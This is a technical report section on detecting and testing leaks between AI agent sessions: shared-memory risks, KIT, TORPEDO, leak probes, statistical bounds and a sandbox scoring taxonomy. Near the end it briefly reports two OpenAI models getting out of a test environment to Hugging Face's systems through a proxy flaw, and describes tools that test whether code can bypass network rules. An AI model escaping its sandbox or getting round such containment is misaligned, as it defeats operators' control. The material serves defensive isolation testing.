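| Remedy | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate store for each user | Other users' errors, conventions and private facts | Errors from the same user's earlier sessions | Each user's agent has to learn everything for itself |
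| Owner labels | Retrieval of other users' records, if the system checks the labels | Records with a missing or overly broad label | A label for every record and everything derived from it |
| Expiry | Reuse of old records | Any error reused before the deadline | Useful records disappear too |
| Review before sharing | Errors that a person or a test recognises | Plausible code with an unnoticed error | The reviewer's time |

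Keeping each user's records in a separate store and labelling records by owner can work equally well against accidental disclosure. Lin and colleagues describe a test with simulated users in which the memory system returned one user's records to another. They could stop this by dividing the store, by filtering records by owner or by checking ownership just before the agent received them. Separate stores still seem safer because they don't rely on every record being labelled correctly.

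A label naming a record's owner doesn't show whether the record suits the task. If one user rounds costs for a dashboard on Monday and needs exact costs for an invoice on Tuesday, both sessions have the same owner. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that labels also name the task and the circumstances in which a record applies. They also suggest checking a record again before using it for someone else, or saving only a cleaned description of the problem and writing new code each time. Writing new code avoids carrying over old bugs but discards much of the saved work.

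Labels are harder to maintain when an agent combines several records into a summary. Lin and colleagues describe another experiment, in which deleting part of a conversation also deleted every memory based on it. When the system summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation removed 73.0% of the memories, and its question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four turns at a time, it lost only 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. An operator who expects to remove faulty records should therefore limit each summary to a small part of a session.

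Expiry suits temporary files and facts that go out of date, such as exchange rates. It is a poor defence against faulty scripts, because agents may use a popular script hundreds of times before it expires. If the system extends the deadline whenever an agent uses a record, a frequently used record may never expire, even if it is wrong.

Review works best if it includes tests. A reviewer can easily spot an instruction to round costs to the nearest dollar, but may not notice that a program subtracts the wrong two measurements. A test with a known answer would reveal that error.

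These differences suggest a separate rule for each kind of saved state. Variables and background processes should end with the session, since nobody reviews them and they are usually easy to recreate. Packages and reference data can stay if sessions have read-only access. A user's files should stay in that user's workspace, preferably with checkpoints. Scripts and notes should remain private to the user until they pass a test or review.

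The last rule also clarifies what counts as a session leak. If only reviewed records are permitted, an unreviewed script that reaches another user's session is a leak, and the operator can look for it. If the operator treats the whole shared memory as a permitted channel, no error that passes through it counts as a leak, however much damage it does.

### When the saved work is worth the risk

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues compared the work that memory saves with the cost of the errors it spreads. A simple calculation shows what an operator would need to know. Keeping something is worthwhile if

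$$s > (p_1 - p_0)\,c$$

Here $s$ is the average value of the work it saves per session, $p_0$ is the share of sessions with a wrong result if the operator destroys everything, $p_1$ is the share if the operator keeps it, and $c$ is the average loss from a wrong result.

Suppose a shared memory saves €4 per session but raises the share of wrong results from 2.0% to 2.5%. If a wrong result costs €500, the extra errors cost €2.50 per session and the memory is worth keeping. At €1,000 per wrong result, the extra errors cost €5, which is more than the memory saves. These numbers are invented, and an operator would have to measure the real ones.

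Lin and colleagues propose part of the necessary experiment. They would run the same work with the memory switched off but the same tools available, and set the minimum useful score before the test begins. A fuller experiment could randomly assign teams to one of four arrangements:

- the operator destroys everything after each session;
- only read-only packages survive;
- each user also keeps a private workspace and memory;
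- the whole team shares a memory.

The operator would include some tasks with known answers, because users wouldn't notice many of the wrong answers. The experiment should assign whole teams rather than single sessions, since sessions that share a memory can repeat the same error. It should last for weeks so that the memory has time to fill. The researchers could measure how far a mistake spreads by putting a few faulty but harmless scripts into some of the memories and counting how many later sessions use them.

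Telling 2.0% from 2.5% reliably would take about 14,000 sessions per group, all with known answers, and more if sessions in a team tend to fail together. Memory might also turn out to reduce errors, because agents reuse tested scripts instead of writing new ones. In that case $p_1$ would be lower than $p_0$, and keeping the memory would be worthwhile even if it saved no time.

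## How can session leaks be detected and tested?

Any isolation boundary needs testing, because users can't reliably detect leaks themselves. If a leak corrupts a total, for example, the wrong number can look as plausible as the right one. The most direct test of non-interference, the property that session A doesn't affect what session B observes, is to run B once with A and once without it, then compare B's observations.

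### The with-and-without test

The test needs recordings of both sessions and a fixed state to return to, such as a snapshot of a virtual machine.

1. Restore the state, run B alone and record everything B can observe, including values, file contents and error messages.
2. Repeat this several times. Mark any result that varies, such as a timestamp, and leave it out of the comparison.
3. Restore the state, run A and then run B.
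4. Compare B's results with those from the first step. A difference in an unmarked result is a possible leak.
5. Restore the state again, run A and B at the same time, and make the same comparison.
6. If there is a difference, remove parts of A's code and test again. Stop when removing anything more would make the difference disappear.

The function below carries out the first four steps.

```python
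def find_leaks(state, a, b, repeats=5):
    alone = [run(state, b) for _ in range(repeats)]    # B without A
    after = run(state, a, b)                           # A, then B
    names = set(after).union(*alone)
    return {n for n in names
            if len({r.get(n) for r in alone}) == 1     # constant without A
            and after.get(n) != alone[0].get(n)}       # different with A
```

Here `run` restores the state, runs the sessions in order and returns each of B's results as named text. The function also reports results that appear only after A has run, such as an extra file in a folder.

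In the earlier Python example, A and B had separate dictionaries in one interpreter. The function would report three differences, in the mean, the working directory and the time zone. To find the causes, the tester deletes A's lines one at a time. Deleting the line that changes the directory removes that difference and leaves the other two. All three remain when the tester deletes the line that sets A's tax rate, so that line didn't cause a leak.

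The restored state has to include everything A can change. If A changes a database outside the snapshot, the change may still be there during the run of B that is meant to exclude A. Both runs of B then give the same wrong result, and the test misses the leak.

The clock can cause the opposite error. If A takes ten minutes, B starts ten minutes later than it would alone, and code that uses the current time may give a different result. To account for this, the tester can vary B's start time in the runs without A, or replace A with a program that only waits.

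Running A first shows what A leaves behind, but not conflicts over a port that A releases when it ends, so the fifth step runs both at once. Results then depend on which session reaches each step first, so one run with A and one without aren't enough. Suppose the tester does five runs with A and five without, in random order, and B fails in exactly the five with A. If A had no effect and five runs failed for some other reason, the chance that they would be the five with A is 1 in 252.

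### Why B should replay fixed code

If the model in session B writes new code for each run, the tester can't tell whether a difference between runs comes from session A or from the model. For example, the model may calculate an average with Python's `statistics` library in one run and with NumPy in the next. If session A patched `statistics`, the patch would affect only the first run.

The tester should therefore save the code and inputs from one real session of A and one of B, and run exactly that code every time, without the model.

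Replayed code doesn't react to its surroundings as an agent would. If session A leaves a file called `prices_final.csv` in session B's folder, the replayed code ignores it, but a live model might notice and use it. The tester can partly make up for this by adding harmless commands to session B's code to list the session's folders, processes and settings after each step. Any difference in those lists could influence a model.

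A test with a live model needs many more runs. Reliably detecting a drop in B's success rate from 90% to 80% would take about 200 runs with A and 200 without. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem in their memory experiment by using only tasks that the agent had already solved without the other user's convention.

### KIT's search for leaks between containers

*KIT* (Liu, Gong and Fonseca, 2023) gives the fullest worked example of the method. Its tool, also called KIT, checks whether a program in one container can change the results that a program in another container gets from the Linux kernel.

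Each test has a sender and a receiver, both short sequences of system calls (a program's requests to the kernel). KIT runs the sender in one container and then the receiver in another. It then starts again from the same snapshot and runs only the receiver. Finally, it compares what the receiver's calls returned in the two runs, including any errors.

The researchers started with 98,853 programs, which make almost 10 billion ordered pairs. KIT ran about 31 tests a second on four servers, so testing every pair would have taken about ten years.

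To choose pairs, KIT ran each program separately and recorded which parts of the kernel's memory it read or wrote. A sender can affect a receiver only by changing something the receiver's calls depend on, so KIT kept the pairs in which the sender writes to memory that the receiver reads. This left about 235 million pairs. KIT grouped those that used the same kernel instructions and ran one pair from each group, which took 1.13 million tests and about ten hours. These tests found all nine bugs that KIT discovered, while 8.66 million tests of randomly chosen pairs found only five.

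At first, 15,353 tests showed a difference. KIT reran the receivers at different times to find results that varied on their own. It could ignore only the part of a result that varied and compare the rest. For example, when a program requests details about a file, the timestamp may vary from run to run while the size stays the same, so KIT still compares the size. This reduced the reports to 891.

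KIT then removed differences in things that containers are allowed to share, which left 808 reports. The researchers had spent about three hours describing what namespaces are supposed to separate, but 61 of the remaining reports still concerned things that namespaces don't cover, such as certain device numbers. A company testing its agent platform would need a similar list of permitted channels.

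KIT also removed the sender's calls one at a time to find which one caused each difference. It used the results to sort the 808 reports into 71 groups, and the researchers examined them in about 30 working hours.

The nine bugs were in Linux 5.13, released in 2021. Kernel developers had confirmed six of them and fixed three by the time the paper appeared.

One leak that KIT found involved a list of network packet types. When a program opens a "packet socket" to receive raw network packets, the kernel adds an entry to the list. Programs can read the list as a file, where each container should find only its own entries. But when KIT's sender opened a packet socket, an extra line appeared in the receiver's file. The kernel checked an entry's container only if the entry named a network device, and showed all other entries to every container. An earlier patch to the same function fixed a similar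 leak but missed this one.

An extra line in that file would rarely cause an accident, but another of the bugs could stop B's network traffic. Programs can mark network packets as part of one stream with a number called a flow label. The kernel normally allows any label, but once a program reserves one for itself, other programs have to register theirs. This rule should apply only within that program's container. In Linux 5.13 it applied to every container, so a reservation by the sender made the receiver's transmissions fail.

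KIT couldn't predict the flow-label bug from its memory records, because the kernel stored the flow-label setting by rewriting its own instructions instead of writing to ordinary memory. Randomly chosen pairs of test programs did reveal the bug. Testers who select pairs by what they share should therefore include some random pairs too.

When Liu and colleagues tried KIT on seven known bugs, it detected five. It missed one because the bug affected results that vary even without a leak, which KIT ignores. It missed the other because the receiver needed a number that the sender obtains only while running. KIT also runs the two programs in sequence, so it can miss leaks that occur only when both run at once. All nine new bugs it found were in the kernel's networking code, perhaps because many of the starting programs used that code. Finding none elsewhere is therefore weaker evidence that the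 rest of the kernel is free of leaks.

Later research has measured slowdowns, which KIT doesn't look for. In *Locked In, Leaked Out*, Anjali and Swift (2025) counted the kernel locks that two copies of a program both used. A lock lets only one program at a time change a shared part of the kernel, so one copy can delay the other wherever both use the same lock. For a video conversion program, they found an average of 15 such locks in ordinary containers, 8 under gVisor and about 4 in Firecracker microVMs. The locks most often belonged to the file system's record of pending changes and the part of the kernel that allocates memory.

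A common lock shows only that a delay is possible, so Anjali and Swift also measured delays. They ran one program for 80 minutes and added a competing program every ten minutes until there were seven. All the programs constantly requested and released memory. The first program slowed down when the programs ran directly on the host, in ordinary containers or under gVisor. In Firecracker, the competing programs did not slow it after start-up, because each microVM had already received its memory from the host.

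In *Bugs in Pods*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied bugs in the software that starts and manages containers. They concluded that testing could not detect 78.79% of these bugs because there was no suitable test program or no way to recognise a wrong result. KIT provides a way to recognise wrong results by checking the receiver's behaviour against how it behaves without the sender.

### Tests that pollute later tests

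Software developers have long had a similar problem with automated tests. A project may run hundreds of tests in one process to save start-up time. If one test changes a global setting and doesn't restore it, a later test can fail even though the code it checks is correct. Developers call the first test a polluter and the second a victim. When A and B share a Python process, A can be the polluter and B the victim.

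The simplest way to find pollution is to run the tests in a different order. If a test passes alone but fails after others, one or more of them probably changed something it depends on. If there is a single polluter, the developer can find it by repeatedly halving the list of earlier tests. Running half of them, followed by the failing test, shows which half contains the polluter. For 499 earlier tests, nine such runs are enough. The search can fail if the test breaks only after two other tests have both run.

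Another method compares the process's global variables and loaded modules before and after each test. This finds a polluter even if the project has no victim yet. It also reports harmless changes, such as a library that a test loaded for the first time.

Pollution can also make a test pass when it should fail, because an earlier test set up something it needs. Similarly, an agent's session B may work only because session A installed a package on the same machine, and nobody notices until B fails on a clean machine. The with-and-without test detects this too, because it reports any difference, not only failures.

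### Work that escapes a container's limits

A container can also slow its neighbours by causing work that its own limits don't cover. To find such cases, McDonough, Gao and colleagues, in *TORPEDO* (2022), searched for programs that make a machine do more work than its containers may request. In slightly simplified notation, they tried to make this number as large as possible:

$$\delta = R_H - \sum_i \mathrm{Alloc}_i$$

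Here $R_H$ is the processor time the whole machine uses, and $\mathrm{Alloc}_i$ is the amount allowed to container $i$. If three containers are each allowed one core and the machine is using 3.1 cores, the extra 0.1 may be ordinary overhead. If it is using five cores, something is probably running outside the limits.

TORPEDO ran three containers at once, each limited to one core, and measured the machine's total processor use in five-second rounds. It made small changes to the programs in the containers, kept the versions that raised the total, and changed those again. When the total looked suspicious, it removed system calls one at a time to find the smallest program that still produced the suspicious use.

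The search found three new ways for a container to exceed its processor limit. In one, a container requested a kind of network connection that the kernel didn't support. For each request, the kernel started a helper program outside the container to look for the missing part. A container that used 0.2% of the machine's processor time could cause a total load of 10%. McDonough and colleagues report this as an increase of almost 120 times, although these two figures imply an increase of 50 times.

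TORPEDO also confirmed known problems. For example, when a program crashes, the kernel may start another program outside the container to save a record of the crash, which can multiply the container's load by more than 200. The research focused on deliberate attacks, but an agent could easily run code that crashes in a loop by accident.

In another of the new findings, Docker's own management program used 25% of the machine's total processor capacity while removing a container with 100,000 folders, and 15% while removing one with 20,000. The container's limits didn't apply to this work. An agent that installs many software packages might create thousands of folders without intending to cause trouble, and removing its container would then slow down neighbouring sessions after its own had ended.

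The search covered only processor time, so it provides no evidence about memory or disk limits. It found no such excess under gVisor, only a fault that crashed the container making the request.

### A test for each layer

In the spreadsheet example, the company can test each layer with a harmless probe. A makes a small change that the tester can recognise, and B checks for it. Testers should run the memory and disk probes on a separate machine, because these probes could disrupt real sessions if a limit fails.

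| Layer | What A does | What B checks | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module patch | Adds an attribute called `leak_probe` to `statistics` | Whether `statistics` has that attribute | It does not |
| Environment variable | Sets `LEAK_PROBE` | The variable, in its own code and in a program it starts | Not set in either |
| File | Writes a small file one folder above its own, and tries to delete a test file of B's | Both files | A's file is not visible and B's is still there |
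| Process | Starts a program with a unique name that only waits | The list of running programs | The name is missing |
| Port | Starts a server on port 8080 | Whether B can start one on the same port | B's server starts |
| Memory | Requests more memory than its limit | A fixed calculation and its running time | A fails; B gets the same result within its time limit |
| Disk | Writes data until something stops it | Whether B can save a 100 MB file | A reaches its own limit; B can save |
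| Package | Installs an old version of a test package | The version that B loads | B's version has not changed |
| Credential | Uses its own token to try to change a test row in B's tables | The row | The database refuses, and the row has not changed |
| Stored memory | Saves a note that contains a unique string | Notes on the same subject | The string does not appear |
| Teardown | Ends with a program running, a file saved and its token unexpired | The old program, file and token, from a new session and from the host | All three are gone or no longer work |

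These results assume the company wants to separate the sessions at every layer. If A and B are meant to use the same package folder, a changed package version isn't a leak under the company's rules, though it can still break B.

A row that never reports a leak may have a faulty check. For example, B might look for A's file in the wrong folder. The tester should plant a leak in each row and confirm that the test finds it. For the file probe, the tester can give both sessions write access to the same folder. For the module probe, the tester can run both sessions in one interpreter.

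Some planted leaks should be hard to notice. A missing file causes an error, but a changed rounding rule may alter session B's total by only a cent. If B's code prints the total to the nearest hundred euros, the comparison can't detect that change.

### Detection in live systems

Tests before release cover only the sessions that the company thought of. Detection during normal work can cover every session, but an operator checking whether session A leaked into session B usually has no run of B without A for comparison.

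One method is to put a different random string in each session's files and saved notes, then have a program search the other sessions' tool results, files and outgoing messages for it. If session A's string appears in session B's records, data has crossed between them. Such strings could have revealed the ChatGPT leak of March 2023 when one user's stored data reached another. The search misses a leak if the agent summarises A's file and leaves out the string. It also can't detect that A has changed the number format B uses, because no text passes from A to B.

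Comparing the environment before and after each session finds changes even if they haven't caused harm yet. The operator can list files, package versions, running programs, open ports and settings before the session starts, then list them again after teardown. This misses any change the session reversed before it ended, although another session may have used the wrong value in the meantime. If several sessions share a workspace, the comparison also doesn't show which one made a change.

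Logs can show which session took an action if every entry includes a session identifier. If a file is deleted, the operator can look up which session gave the command and which others had used the file. But patching a function inside a shared Python process normally leaves no log entry, and if the company's backend sends B's request under A's identifier, the log will name the wrong session. Separate logs can also get mixed together. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *System log isolation for containers* that earlier research had hardly discussed how to keep containers' system logs apart.

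*From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes an evaluation of whether two open-source monitoring programs, Sysdig and Falco, detect faulty settings and attempts to gain extra permissions. An accident may involve neither, since one session can delete another's files with a normal command and permissions it already has.

Alerts on resource use can warn the operator that A is filling a disk or that B is taking much longer than usual, but they don't detect wrong results. TORPEDO shows that a container's reported resource use can look normal while the work it causes slows the host. An alert should therefore compare the host's total resource use with the sum for all its containers.

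To find wrong results, the company can apply the with-and-without test to a sample of finished sessions. It replays B's saved code and inputs in a clean environment and compares the result with B's original answer. If the company replays 100 sessions a day and 1 in 1,000 has a wrong result because of a leak, it will find one about every ten days. The replay needs to use outside data as it was during the original session, because a changed exchange rate, for example, would otherwise look like a leak.

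### How much a clean result shows

Suppose the company runs 300 tests and finds no leak. If each test had a probability $p$ of finding one, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a company runs 300 tests and finds no leaks, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. If one of the 300 tests finds a leak, that limit rises to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a leak.

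This calculation requires independent tests, drawn at random from the pairs of sessions the company wants to know about. Replaying one pair 300 times doesn't give 300 independent tests, because the same code starting from the same state will mostly do the same thing each time. If the tester forgets to restore the state between tests, something left behind by one test can affect the results of many others.

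The 1% also applies only to the kinds of sessions tested. Anjali and Swift note that isolation depends on what the programs do. Two programs that only calculate may hardly affect each other even as ordinary processes, while two that constantly create files may slow each other down. So a clean result for spreadsheet sessions is weak evidence about sessions that compile software.

If the test finds only 80% of the planted leaks, a true leak rate of 1.25% would produce about as many findings as a 1% rate would with a perfect test. The company should therefore treat a limit of 1% as about 1.25%. Real leaks may be harder to find than planted ones, so even this figure could be too low.

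A low average leak rate can hide a serious leak between two particular programs. 200 programs form 40,000 ordered pairs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. If only one pair leaks, 300 random tests have less than a 1% chance of including it. Pairs of identical programs are worth testing too, because in three of the nine bugs KIT found, the sender and receiver did the same thing.

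One machine would need about 14 days to test every pair at 30 seconds each, so a company with 100 machines could finish in a few hours. If some leaks occur only after two other sessions have run, there are 8 million combinations to test. The company can then use KIT's approach and concentrate on sessions that write to the files, tables or settings that another session reads.

### Scoring a sandbox by layer

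Scoring a sandbox would take less work than running thousands of tests. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, which appeared in March 2026, proposes scoring seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer is scored from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for how finely the operator can set the rules.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
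|---|---|---|
| 0 | No restriction | Full access to the user's files |
| 1 | The agent's code can get around the restriction | Proxy settings that a program may ignore |
| 2 | A separate program enforces it, and the operator can change it | An ordinary container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can weaken it during the session | A system-call filter |
| 4 | What it protects does not exist inside the sandbox | A key that stays in an outside proxy |

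*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* scores 26 products and describes its first version as still awaiting community review. E2B, the microVM service from the checkpoint comparison, gets 4 for compute isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read its keys as environment variables.

The scores seem most useful for showing such gaps. The author warns that a strong virtual machine with an open network and unprotected credentials gives a false sense of security. The database accidents described earlier fit this warning, because a separate kernel wouldn't have prevented them.

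The scores describe what separates an agent from its host and from outside services, but not what separates one session from another. A microVM gets 4 for compute isolation whether it holds one session or twenty. Under the taxonomy, local destruction also counts as "addressed" if compute isolation and the file boundary both score at least 2. A container in which A and B share a project folder can meet that rule, even though A can delete B's files. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, classifies its sandboxes by tools, host and network, none of which specifically covers other sessions.

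The scores also depend on how a product is supposed to work. An outside proxy that keeps keys away from the agent gets a 4 for credentials, but Docker's proxy had this design and could still send a key to the wrong server. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by Coder's chief executive, tries to score the test environment from which two OpenAI models reached Hugging Face's systems in 2026. He gives its network boundary a 2, which should mean that code inside can't get around it, but the models got out through a flaw in the proxy.

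When products are used together, the taxonomy uses the highest score any of them gets at each layer. If one product provides a microVM and another a network filter, the combination gets credit for both, which is correct only if the microVM's traffic goes through the filter.

The taxonomy ranks hands-on tests as the most reliable evidence. It describes scores based on documentation and source code as preliminary and not a replacement for a security audit. According to TechRadar, nearly all the published scores came from documentation.

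The project also offers a program that an operator can run inside a sandbox to check the sandbox's scores. The program tries to open protected files without changing them and tests whether code can bypass the network rules. It may fail to recognise a virtual machine that has a standard kernel and wrongly score it 0 for compute isolation, and it can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox. The project generally prefers this program's scores to those from documentation, so an operator should check any surprising 0 before accepting it.

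The program could help a company notice that a software update has weakened a setting. But it runs in one session at a time, so it can't show whether a change by A reaches B. To test that, the company still needs to run two sessions and compare the results with B running alone.
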